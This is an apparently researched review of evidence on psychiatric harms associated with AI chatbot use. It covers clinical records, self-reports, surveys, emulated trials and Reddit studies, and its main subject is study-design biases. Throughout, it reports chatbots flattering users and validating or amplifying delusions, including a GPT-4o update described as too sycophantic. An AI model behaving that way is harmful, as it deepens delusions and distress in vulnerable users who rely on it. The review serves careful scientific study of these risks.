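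Studies of public posts also tend to escape formal review. Do and colleagues used posts on Reddit forums about companion apps to measure expressions of grief, stress and suicidal thinking around changes to the apps. US boards often treat such work as exempt, or as not involving human subjects, because anyone can read the posts. The people who wrote them may disagree, since someone who tells a few hundred fellow users that life is not worth living without a chatbot companion has not agreed to have that post used as an example in a journal. Readers can also find a post's author by searching for a quoted sentence. Researchers can reduce the risk by reporting only totals or by paraphrasing any post they discuss.

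A researcher who reads such material may come across someone in immediate danger. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect other people whom their patients threaten. The ruling leaves unclear what a data analyst owes to a stranger who writes about suicide. Ethics boards therefore usually expect the study protocol to include a plan for such cases, and the consent form should tell participants when the researchers will break confidentiality.

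Anonymity can prevent researchers from helping people who are still at risk. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected online. King's College London gave ethics approval. The group removed identifying details before sharing the reports and passed on no contact information. This protected the people described, about half of whom had been reported on by a relative, partner or friend. But 30 reports described ongoing symptoms and 11 mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the researchers could not contact any of these people. Only the support group could have acted, and only if someone there read each report soon after it arrived.

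Acting quickly on public posts can also be dangerous. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released an app that scanned Twitter for signs of despair and alerted the writer's followers. The charity withdrew it within about ten days, after critics objected that people had not agreed to the monitoring and that a stalker could use the alerts.

A study that follows chatbot users as events unfold can avoid both problems if it plans for them. When they enroll, participants can name a person to call. An independent office can hold the names while the researchers see only codes, and a clinician can read flagged messages the same day. The researchers should record each time the clinician steps in, with the date, because a phone call that prevents a hospital admission also changes the outcome they are measuring.

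## Clinical notes and self-reports of harm in Denmark, Tennessee and an online support group

Much of the evidence on real cases comes from three collections. Two teams searched psychiatric records for notes that mentioned chatbots, one in central Denmark and one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A third team, at King's College London, coded reports that affected people and their families had sent to a support group. Together, the collections leave little doubt that clinicians and families are seeing AI-associated delusions. They cannot show how common these delusions are or whether chatbots cause them, because each contains only what someone chose to record.

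### How the three teams found and rated cases

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, searched 10.7 million notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, suggested by ChatGPT, so they would have missed a note that mentioned only "Gemini" or "an AI". The search found 181 notes on 126 patients.

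Two of the researchers read these notes independently and judged whether chatbot use "potentially contributes to psychopathology". They resolved disagreements by discussion, and the article does not give their rate of agreement. They concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The others fell into smaller groups, such as mania and obsessive checking, whose exact sizes the team could not publish under privacy rules. The criteria included patients whose delusions were fed by a chatbot and patients whose delusions were simply about one, so the 38 may include people whose delusions were about a chatbot but not caused or worsened by it.

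Bergson and colleagues separated these two situations. They searched Vanderbilt's notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords, which included "ChatGPT" and "AI" according to an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They kept only the 73 patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and two raters sorted them into three groups. Seventeen had used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. For the remaining 28, the notes suggested that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse, and the researchers called these cases "AI psychosis". The raters agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third person settled the disagreements.

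The team then sorted the 28 cases by the roles that Torous and his colleagues had proposed. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. One case fitted no role. Agreement between raters was 83.3%, but amplifiers were so common that two raters assigning roles at random in these proportions would still agree 47% of the time. The raters did not see the conversations. They inferred what the chatbot had done from a clinician's account, which often rests on what a patient or relative remembers.

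Morrin and colleagues analyzed responses to an online form that the Human Line Project ran from August 7, 2025, to February 2, 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail from the 237 submitted, they had 185 reports, 95 of them first-hand and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. Pairs of clinicians rated each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third rater settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 reports, and validation by the chatbot in 50 of those.

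The researchers measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 1 for deaths by suicide and 0.80 for loss of sleep. It was only 0.52 for each of the study's two most important variables: whether the person had delusions and whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Raters often cannot tell from a few paragraphs on a web form how firmly someone held a belief.

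### What the cases suggest

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. This fits the raters' view that chatbots more often worsened an existing or emerging illness than started a new one, and suggests researchers should look for effects first in people who already have symptoms.

Among the support group's 102 reports with delusions, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 involved persecutory ones. Morrin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. Researchers could test this in a short, mild experiment by checking whether a chatbot's agreement strengthens flattering ideas more than threatening ones.

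The outcomes reported vary with the source of the cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough information to classify, 35 described a death by suicide, while the support group's 185 reports included four such deaths. Someone who relied only on the news would get a wrong idea of the usual outcome. Only one of the 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical documents.

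A form's questions can also skew the results. In the support group's data, 59% of the second-hand reports seemed to describe a new mental illness, compared with 32% of the first-hand reports. But the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so raters could easily mistake an old illness for a new one. They also agreed poorly on this item (kappa 0.35). The 59% figure is therefore weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill.

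### Lessons from reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators have used this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, a practice called spontaneous reporting, and analysts search the reports for signals, which are combinations of drug and illness that deserve a proper study. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection.

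A few dozen case reports, or even a few hundred, cannot settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, because psychosis is common enough that many ChatGPT users would develop it by coincidence. For much rarer conditions, a few reports can be nearly enough. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* about severe malformations in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. Such malformations were otherwise so rare that a handful in one practice was strong evidence that the drug caused them.

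When an illness also occurs without the drug, analysts compare reports about that drug with reports about other drugs. Suppose a registry received 100 reports about one chatbot, 60 of which described delusions, and 50 reports about all other chatbots, 20 of which did. The reporting odds ratio would be (60/40) ÷ (20/30), or 2.25. A value well above 1 suggests a link between that chatbot and delusions in particular. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many people use each product.

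The method assumes that people are equally ready to report every combination of product and harm. News coverage can easily make that assumption false. After a run of stories about ChatGPT and delusions, a family whose son became delusional while using ChatGPT is more likely to report it than a family whose son became depressed while using a different chatbot. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the support group's reports, but Morrin and colleagues note that this may simply reflect its share of the market.

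### Why the records cannot give a rate

Clinical notes miss most chatbot use. In Denmark, it was recorded in the notes of only 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23%). For six months, Diel, Weber and colleagues (*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 2026) asked every new patient at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 30.1% had. The German patients were asked later, when chatbots were more popular, and they had different illnesses, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Even if only 3% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 1,600 people, and fewer than one in ten of them would have had it recorded in their notes.

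Many patients do not volunteer that they use chatbots. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician. Even when a patient mentions a chatbot, a busy clinician has little reason to record harmless uses, such as help with a recipe. More than three years of Vanderbilt's records yielded only 17 psychotic patients with harmless AI use.

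Clinicians are more likely to record chatbot use that seems harmful, so the share of harmful cases in their notes is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbot use harms patients. The Danish notes described possible harm in 38 of the 126 patients recorded as using chatbots. They also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and there were probably many more whom nobody wrote about.

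Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the Danish study shows "only the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded. But the number of people harmed by chatbots could still be below 38, because some of the 38 patients might have been just as ill without one. The study cannot show whether its count is too low or too high. Olsen and colleagues say that they do not know what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot, and that their results do not measure incidence, the rate at which new cases occur.

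The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-generated entries. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), cites the Danish research and states that chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions". The researchers did not make that causal claim, but anyone who counts incidents from such a database would include it.

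### More first episodes, or more questions?

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) whose chatbot use had reportedly worsened their psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients with harmless use and 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no documented use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Julia Sheffield, one of the team, told Psychiatric News that such people are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. This explanation is plausible because chatbots readily offer answers.

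Clinicians also ask more questions at a first episode. They take a full history, talk to the family and look for a trigger, such as drugs or lost sleep. With a patient they have known for ten years, they may spend the visit on medication and housing. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 first-episode patients and 4,000 established ones, and chatbots worsen the psychosis of 2% of each group, or 20 and 80 patients. If clinicians discover and record 60% of the first-episode cases but only 10% of the others, the notes will contain 12 first-episode cases and 8 others. First episodes would make up 60% of the recorded cases even though the risk was the same in both groups.

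The comparison with harmless use offers some protection against this error, because if clinicians asked everyone in a first episode about chatbots and recorded every answer, their notes would contain more harmless use too. But a clinician looking for the cause of a breakdown will record a chatbot that seems to have encouraged it and leave out one that helped with homework. Casual mentions of harmless use, such as asking a chatbot for recipes, are more likely to build up over years of routine visits. The difference between the groups could therefore reflect what clinicians record at each stage, and the study cannot separate this from real vulnerability.

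### Two percentages with different denominators

The 28 cases are 0.013% of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures are all small, but the first is a share of patients, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages.

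Vanderbilt's figure covers 40 months. It counts patients with diagnosed psychosis if a chatbot was blamed in their notes for making it worse, as a share of all mental health patients, including those who have never used a chatbot. OpenAI's figure covers one week and counts users whose messages suggest psychosis or mania, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Even if chatbots harmed nobody, people with psychosis would still send such messages, so OpenAI's figure might hardly change. Either figure could be ten times larger without casting doubt on the other, so they can't confirm each other.

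The percentage depends on which patients are in the denominator. If one in 20 of Vanderbilt's mental health patients had psychosis, the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of the patients with psychosis. The 38 Danish patients with possible harm are 0.07% of the patients in that study. This matches OpenAI's figure for weekly users, but the two percentages aren't comparable because the Danish count includes eating disorders and obsessive checking.

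### Cases after the release of GPT-4o

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after OpenAI's May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model that became known for sycophancy. Bergson and colleagues note the timing but say their design cannot establish causation. Most of the 24-to-four split can be explained without GPT-4o.

The study found that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release. The study period ran from December 1, 2022, to April 15, 2026, and 57% of it fell after the release, so a constant rate would have put about 16 cases there. But the rate should have risen, because ChatGPT had opened to the public only the day before the study period began. If chatbot use among patients grew steadily from zero and the risk per user never changed, about 23 cases would fall after the release.

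Clinicians also became more aware of the problem during those years, which Østergaard thinks explains part of the rise in the Danish notes. A case recorded after May 2024 also did not necessarily involve GPT-4o. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, eight months before the study period ended.

The researchers could run a better test on the Vanderbilt data by comparing the dates of the 28 harmful cases with those of the 17 patients whose use was harmless. If the harmless mentions rose just as quickly after May 2024, growing use and awareness would be the more likely explanation. If the harmful cases rose much faster, there would be more reason to suspect the model. With only 17 patients for comparison, the answer would be very uncertain.

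### Harms that began in mid-2025

The support group's reports show a similar pattern. Of the 185, 86 gave the month the harm began, mostly between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between chats and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. They add that the cluster may merely reflect growing use.

The survey's dates are another possible explanation, because harms from the months around the form's opening were the most likely to be reported. Someone who fell ill in early 2024 and recovered by summer may never have looked for a support group that started collecting reports a year later, and someone who fell ill in December 2025 may not have understood what was happening before data collection ended in early February.

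This effect can be large. Suppose harms began at the same rate every month and people reported them two to eight months later, with every delay equally likely. A form open from early August to early February would then collect the most reports about harms that began in early June. Nearly three-quarters of the reported harms would have begun from April through September, even though harms were no more likely to begin in those months. The assumed delays are a guess, but a reasonable one, given that symptoms had lasted four months in the median report.

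More data from the same form could settle much of this. If reports collected during 2026 and 2027 still show a peak in mid-2025, something probably happened at that time. If the peak moves later along with the collection period, the form is producing it.

### Asking patients and controls the same questions

The main fault in these collections is that nobody asked all patients the same questions, and a case-control study would fix that. Researchers start with people who have the illness, called cases, and find comparable people who do not, called controls. They ask both groups about their earlier chatbot use and compare the answers. If 60 of 300 cases and 30 of 300 controls had used chatbots heavily, the odds of heavy use would be 60/240 among the cases and 30/270 among the controls, an odds ratio of 2.25. If the illness is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk of illness among heavy users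 divided by the risk among everyone else.

A case-control design suits psychosis because it starts with people who are already ill. If one in ten controls is a heavy chatbot user, about 280 cases and 280 controls would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. A large early-psychosis service, or several smaller ones together, could recruit that many. A study that follows healthy people would need 88,000 person-years in each group for the same chance.

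Comparing cases with controls only works if researchers question both groups in the same way. Suppose that 10% of each group are heavy chatbot users, so there is no link, but that clinical notes mention this for 60% of the heavy users among the cases and 10% of those among the controls. The notes would then show heavy use in 6% of cases and 1% of controls, an odds ratio of about 6. Routine questions can also change results a great deal in practice. UC Davis Health's *Tablet-based screening doubles detection of psychosis symptoms in youth* (2023) reports that clinics that gave patients a standard questionnaire about psychotic symptoms found a psychosis spectrum disorder in 5.6% of them, compared with 2.6% at clinics that relied on the staff's judgment.

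Several groups now urge clinicians to ask about chatbots, but not all of their proposals would produce controls. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) recommends asking patients with "new-onset psychosis, mania, or marked behavioural change" about chatbots as routinely as about drugs, and recording the answers in a structured form so that researchers can combine them. A psychiatrist quoted in University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* has likewise begun asking his patients, who already have a diagnosis and a referral for psychosis care. If clinicians ask only patients like these, they will count cases better but still not know whether chatbot use is more common among such patients than among other people. A JAMA Psychiatry article, which KUOW's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* describes, calls for routinely asking mental health clients in general.

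The Essen clinic shows that this is practical, since its patients filled in a short questionnaire before they saw a clinician and 77% answered the question about chatbots. A psychiatric service could do the same with everyone who arrives for the first time, and later use the patients with psychosis as cases and those with depression or anxiety as controls. Nobody would know for certain which group a patient belonged to when they answered the questions. If chatbots also worsen depression, heavy users would be more common among the controls too, and the study would underestimate the effect on psychosis. A second control group from the general population would help reveal this.

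The questions should cover chatbot use, not its consequences. Shah and Morrin suggest asking which models a patient uses, for what and how often, and controls could be asked the same questions. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* also covers attachment to the AI and the patient's sense of reality. Those topics matter for treatment, but psychosis itself may cause a person to lose their sense of reality, so the answers cannot be used to measure exposure.

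Memory is another problem, because a family trying to make sense of a breakdown will think harder about the months before it than a family with nothing to explain. Researchers could check both groups' answers against saved conversations, which are dated. They should ask about the period before the first symptoms, not just the weeks before admission, though the first symptoms will often be hard to date because a prodrome can last for years.

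Even a well-run case-control study would be subject to confounding by indication and reverse causation. It would also examine chatbot use in general, and could reveal little about the effect of chatbots validating delusions, because most controls have never told a chatbot anything delusional.

No study of this kind seems to be under way. The closest published work is a survey by Buck and Maheux (2026), *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, which asked young adults at higher and lower risk of psychosis the same questions about AI. However, it compared levels of risk rather than people with and without the illness, and it measured risk and asked about AI at the same time.

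South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes Morrin's project to search anonymized psychiatric records. Morrin plans to find out how often notes mention chatbots and which groups of patients use them most, and then to review the records of some people with psychosis for signs that chatbots played a part. Because the project depends on mentions in notes, it will partly measure which patients clinicians choose to ask. If the trust added a compulsory question about chatbots to the form for every new patient, the same records could supply both cases and controls within a few years.

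## Comparing users with similar non-users in a US survey and on Reddit

A survey avoids the main weakness of clinical notes because everyone answers the same questions. Public posts have some of this advantage, since researchers can apply one measure to everything a person has written. Several teams have used surveys or posts to compare people who use chatbots often with people who use them less or not at all. They studied outcomes such as depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, which are common enough to show up among a few thousand people, but none measured delusions or psychotic episodes.

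The hard part is finding non-users who resemble the users closely enough for a fair comparison.

### A survey taken once

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an online survey that 20,847 American adults took in April and May 2025. The survey included the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question measure of depressive symptoms over the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. About 10% of participants used AI daily, and 32.0% of them scored 10 or more, compared with 25.9% of the other participants.

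The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the country. Daily users then had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Because depression at this level is common, the risk rises less than the odds. From a starting risk of 25.9%, odds 29% higher correspond to a risk of about 31%, or 1.2 times as high.

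In the survey, personal use of AI was associated with more symptoms, while use for work or school was not. This difference could reflect a harmful effect of personal use, but it is hard to interpret because people who use AI at work have jobs, and people with jobs tend to be less depressed. Symptoms did not clearly increase with heavier use. Compared with people who never used AI, daily users scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. These results are no evidence that harm grows with use, but they don't rule it out, because the margins of error overlap widely.

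Perlis and colleagues also checked whether AI use was just a marker for spending a lot of time online. They found no correlation between AI use and social media use, and adjusting for social media use did not change the result. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, asked whether people were using AI for emotional advice, to look things up or to improve their writing. The survey's categories of personal, work and school use are too broad to show this.

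The main limitation is that participants reported their AI use and their symptoms at the same time. Depression may have led some of them to use AI more. The researchers also did not adjust for psychiatric illnesses that some participants may have had for years. They write that their results fit AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither causing the other.

### The trial that the same team imitated

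Four months later, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) published *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, which followed people over time. It used target trial emulation, in which researchers write a protocol for the randomized trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as they can using existing data. The data came from three waves of a national survey between June 18, 2024, and January 8, 2025, so they are older than the January study's data.

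| Part of the protocol | The trial one would have liked | What the survey offered |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | US adults willing to accept either assignment | 19,099 people aged 18 or over who joined an online survey |
| Time zero | The day of random assignment | The baseline survey, when people reported their AI use |
| Strategies | Use AI at least several times a week, or use it less or never | The same two levels of use, as people reported them |
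| Outcome | PHQ-9 score some months later | Change in PHQ-9 score among the 3,109 who returned |
| Adjustment | Little needed, because chance balances the groups | Weights, which can balance only what the survey recorded |

Time zero is the moment when researchers decide who is eligible and start counting outcomes. Randomization sets this moment in a trial, but researchers can easily get it wrong in observational data. Suppose they grouped people by how much they used AI in the six months after time zero. A woman who used it every night, had a breakdown in the second month and then stopped would count as a light user, and her breakdown would make light use look dangerous. Grouping people by the use they reported at time zero avoids this mistake.

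At follow-up, frequent users' scores had changed by 0.18 points less than other people's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. A negative number favors frequent use, but zero is well within the interval. The researchers found no significant effect with other definitions of the outcome either. In HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, they suggest that the results of earlier one-time surveys "may have arisen from confounding" and that any effect on the whole population is probably modest.

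### Why the two results can differ

The team's explanation is plausible. A study that tracks changes in symptoms from a known starting point is much less exposed to confounding and reverse causation than a one-time survey.

It can miss a real harm, though, if the harm came before the baseline survey. Someone who started talking to a chatbot every day in 2023 and became depressed that autumn would enter the 2024 survey as a frequent user with a high score. If the score then stayed the same, the study would record no change and therefore no harm. Drug researchers avoid this by following new users from their first prescription. For example, large observational studies had suggested that hormone treatment after menopause protected women's hearts, but a randomized trial then found that it did not. When Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed one of those observational studies as if it were a series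 of trials that followed women from the start of treatment, they got results much closer to the randomized trial's.

The two studies also defined users differently. The one-time survey looked at daily use, while the emulated trial counted anyone who used AI at least several times a week. In the one-time survey, 46% of the people who used AI at least that often did not use it daily. If daily use raised scores by about one point, as the one-time survey suggested, and less frequent use had no effect, the average increase in the emulated trial's broader group would be only about half a point, which is within the trial's confidence interval. So although the emulated trial is better evidence about the direction of cause and effect, it does not rule out an effect of daily use as large as the one-time survey suggested.

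The emulated trial's last wave ended in January 2025, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April, so its null result is weak evidence about that version of the model. Five out of six people also never returned for follow-up. If those whose mood got worse were less likely to answer another survey, the study would miss some of the harm.

Other emulated trials show how a future study of chatbots could improve on this. *How work hours affect well-being* used a New Zealand survey to estimate the effect of working ten more or ten fewer hours a week. It took people's characteristics from one wave, their working hours from the next and their well-being from a third, so the characteristics it adjusted for came before the exposure. An hour of chatbot use a day is also a clearer strategy than "several times a week", which covers both someone who asks for help with two emails and someone who talks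 to a chatbot all night. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults* repeated its analysis without people who were already depressed at time zero. Doing the same with chatbots would separate whether they cause depression from whether they prolong it.

### Matching on a single number

In an ideal comparison, every chatbot user would have a twin who did not use chatbots but was the same in every other way. With more than a few characteristics, such twins become impossible to find. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed in 1983 that researchers do not need them. They can match people on one number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a person with a given set of characteristics *x* is a user:

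e(x) = P(user, given x)

Researchers usually estimate the score with a regression that predicts who is a user. They can then sort everyone into bands with similar scores, compare users with non-users inside each band and average the differences:

effect = Σ (share of all users who are in the band) × (users' average − non-users' average)

Another option is to weight people, as emulated trials often do. Each user counts as 1/e people and each non-user as 1/(1 − e). If five people have a score of 0.2 and one of them uses a chatbot, that user counts as five people and each of the four non-users counts as 1.25, so each group represents all five.

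All of this works only if *x* includes everything that affects both chatbot use and mental health. If researchers never recorded that a man's wife had just left him, his match may be a happily married man with the same age, income and habits.

### Subtracting the change in a comparison group

Difference-in-differences can remove some of the differences that nobody recorded. Researchers measure both groups before and after the exposure begins, and subtract one change from the other:

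effect = (users after − users before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose 4% of the users' posts express loneliness before they start and 7% afterward, while the comparison group goes from 3% to 4%. The estimate is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. The users were lonelier to begin with, but that does not matter, because a constant gap between the groups cancels out. Researchers often get the same number from a regression:

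outcome = a + b × user + c × after + d × (user × after)

Here "user" is 1 for users and 0 for others, "after" is 1 once the exposure has begun, and *d* is the difference-in-differences.

The method depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the chatbot, the users' average would have changed by as much as the comparison group's did. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the two groups' averages were changing by similar amounts before the exposure. If they were, the assumption is more believable, but something else could still have happened to the users around the time they started. Economists found this problem in studies of job training. People often enroll just after their earnings have fallen, and their earnings would have partly recovered anyway, so the training can look more effective than it is. If people turn to a chatbot just after a loss,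 researchers could mistake the effects of the loss for harm from the chatbot.

### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined matching with difference-in-differences to study Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or romantic partner. On the largest Reddit forum about the app, they found 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika". They took each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the starting date, and collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

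The researchers used three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people from general forums about films and cute animals. People in the general group had no real starting date, so the researchers gave them artificial ones. They estimated propensity scores from how often people posted, the words they used, and how much distress they had expressed during the year before. Many Replika users had no good match, so the final comparison included only 57% of Replika users (1,984 people). It therefore provides little evidence about the users who were least like other people on Reddit.

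The researchers measured distress with software trained on posts from forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch. Each cell in the table below gives the difference between matched groups as a percentage, followed by the difference-in-differences estimate, which is apparently in percentage points of a person's posts.

| Language expressing | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people in general forums |
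|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91.0%; +0.58 | +105.9%; +0.58 | +63.3%; +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +51.9%; +1.39 | +28.3%; +0.95 | +37.7%; +0.61 |
| Depression | +6.4%; +1.28 | −4.8% (not significant); +1.83 | +15.0%; +1.67 |

Replika users' language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased relative to every comparison group under both methods, and that consistency is the study's best evidence. The results for depression are less clear, and the two methods contradict each other on some other outcomes. Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar chatbots, Replika users posted 17.7% more often according to the matched difference but 30.2% less often according to the difference-in-differences. Both methods were applied to the same people, so at least one probably misestimates how often they would have posted without Replika.

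Interviews with 18 users of companion apps suggest how an app could make someone lonelier. One person no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Others said the apps had helped them rehearse difficult conversations or get through stressful periods. The researchers did not choose these people to represent all users, so the interviews cannot show which experience is more common.

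### What the Reddit estimates depend on

The article also reports the change in each group separately. On its scale, loneliness rose by only 0.03 among Replika users but fell by 0.43, 0.47 and 0.30 in the comparison groups. The large relative increase in loneliness therefore comes almost entirely from the comparison groups becoming less lonely, and it is an effect of Replika only if its users would otherwise have become less lonely too. Suicidal language rose by 0.12 among Replika users and fell by 0.10 to 0.19 in the comparison groups.

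There is good reason to doubt that. To match lonely Replika users, the researchers had to pick people from other forums who had also been writing like lonely people. Some of those people were probably having an unusually bad year and would have returned to their normal level in the next one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If Replika users are more persistently lonely, they would have improved less, with or without the app. Matching on earlier distress is meant to make the comparison fairer, but in this case it can create the difference that the researchers then attribute to the chatbot.

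The starting date is another weakness, because people's first post about Replika is not their first use of it. The app dates from 2017, and some people must have used it for months before they posted. Their "before" year already includes exposure to the app, which would hide an early effect. Whatever prompted the first post may also have affected their distress. The researchers began collecting posts in January 2023, shortly before Replika removed its erotic role-play and upset many users. People who first posted to mourn that change would show a rise in distress just after their starting date, regardless of how the app had affected them until then.

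Even if people posted on the day they first used the app, they may have started because their life was getting worse. The interviews support this, since many participants had first tried a companion app when they were lonely or had nobody to turn to. Suppose 2% of a man's posts normally express loneliness, but 8% do in the six months after a breakup. He downloads Replika one month after the breakup, and it has no effect on him. The share of his posts expressing loneliness averages 2.5% over the year before he started and 4.5% over the year after. The analysis would attribute the two-point rise to Replika unless his matches went through breakups at the same time.

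Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs of each outcome before the starting date, and saw no systematic divergence. Smoothing can easily hide a month of worsening, so estimating the effect separately for each month would be a better check. If the difference between the groups starts to grow one or two months before people first post, using Replika may be a response to the distress rather than its cause.

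The language measures are also imperfect, because the way people write can't establish a diagnosis. The software was right about 90% of the time on test posts, but suicidal posts are rare in ordinary use. If ten of 1,000 posts expressed suicidal thoughts, software that classified 90% of both kinds correctly would flag nine of those ten, along with 99 others. Such mistakes matter less if they are equally common in every group than if posts about Replika trigger them, for instance when someone writes of losing a companion after an update. People in Replika forums may also write more about loneliness because others there do. The researchers could test this by repeating the analysis without posts from Replika forums, to see whether the same people also sounded lonelier when writing about other topics, such as football or cooking.

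Including users of other chatbots as a comparison group was a good choice. Drug researchers call this an active comparator. For example, *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and immune checkpoint blockade in solid tumors* compared cancer patients on an antidepressant with cancer patients on a sedative, rather than with patients on neither. Everyone in both groups had depression or anxiety, which reduces confounding by indication. ChatGPT is a weaker comparator for Replika because people mostly use it for other reasons. Users of a rival companion app would probably have started for reasons closer to those of Replika users. A difference between the two apps would then also be evidence about how each app behaves.

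### When participants disappear

Following people over time helps only if researchers can find them again. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 (37%) returned, and 108 of those had stopped using the service by then.

People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start did not have clearly lower well-being a year later, once the researchers adjusted for their earlier well-being and later use. People who used it intensively at the time of the follow-up survey had somewhat lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The researchers interpret this as sustained use displacing human company. But they measured later use, company and well-being in the same questionnaire, so unhappy people who saw few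 friends may have turned to the chatbot. When the researchers estimated people's use between the surveys, the association weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start.

People who were worse off at the start were more likely to return, whereas researchers usually worry that the sickest people will drop out. The odds of returning were 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being and 37% lower for each standard deviation of heavier use. Much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them.

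Dropout can distort a comparison of averages. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the original survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the follow-up. Those who returned were less happy to begin with, which may explain some of the difference.

Dropout caused by events after the first survey is harder to correct for. A woman who was well in the first survey, had a breakdown six months later and did not return would look in the data like any healthy person who dropped out. In an invented example, heavy chatbot users have twice the risk of a crisis that other people have. Among people who stay well, 40% return for the follow-up survey. Among people who have a crisis, 10% return if they are not heavy users but only 5% if they are, perhaps because their families have taken away their computers. If crises are rare, the follow-up would find them about equally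 common in both groups, despite the doubled risk.

| | Heavy users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Had a crisis | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Returned after a crisis | 5 | 5 |
| Returned without a crisis | 360 | 380 |
| Crisis rate among those who returned | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The doubled risk has almost disappeared. If 10% of the people with a crisis had returned in both groups, the measured rates would still have been far too low, at 2.7% and 1.3%, but heavy users would have had about twice the risk of the others. A comparison between groups can therefore be roughly right despite heavy dropout among the sick, as long as dropout does not also depend on how much they used the chatbot.

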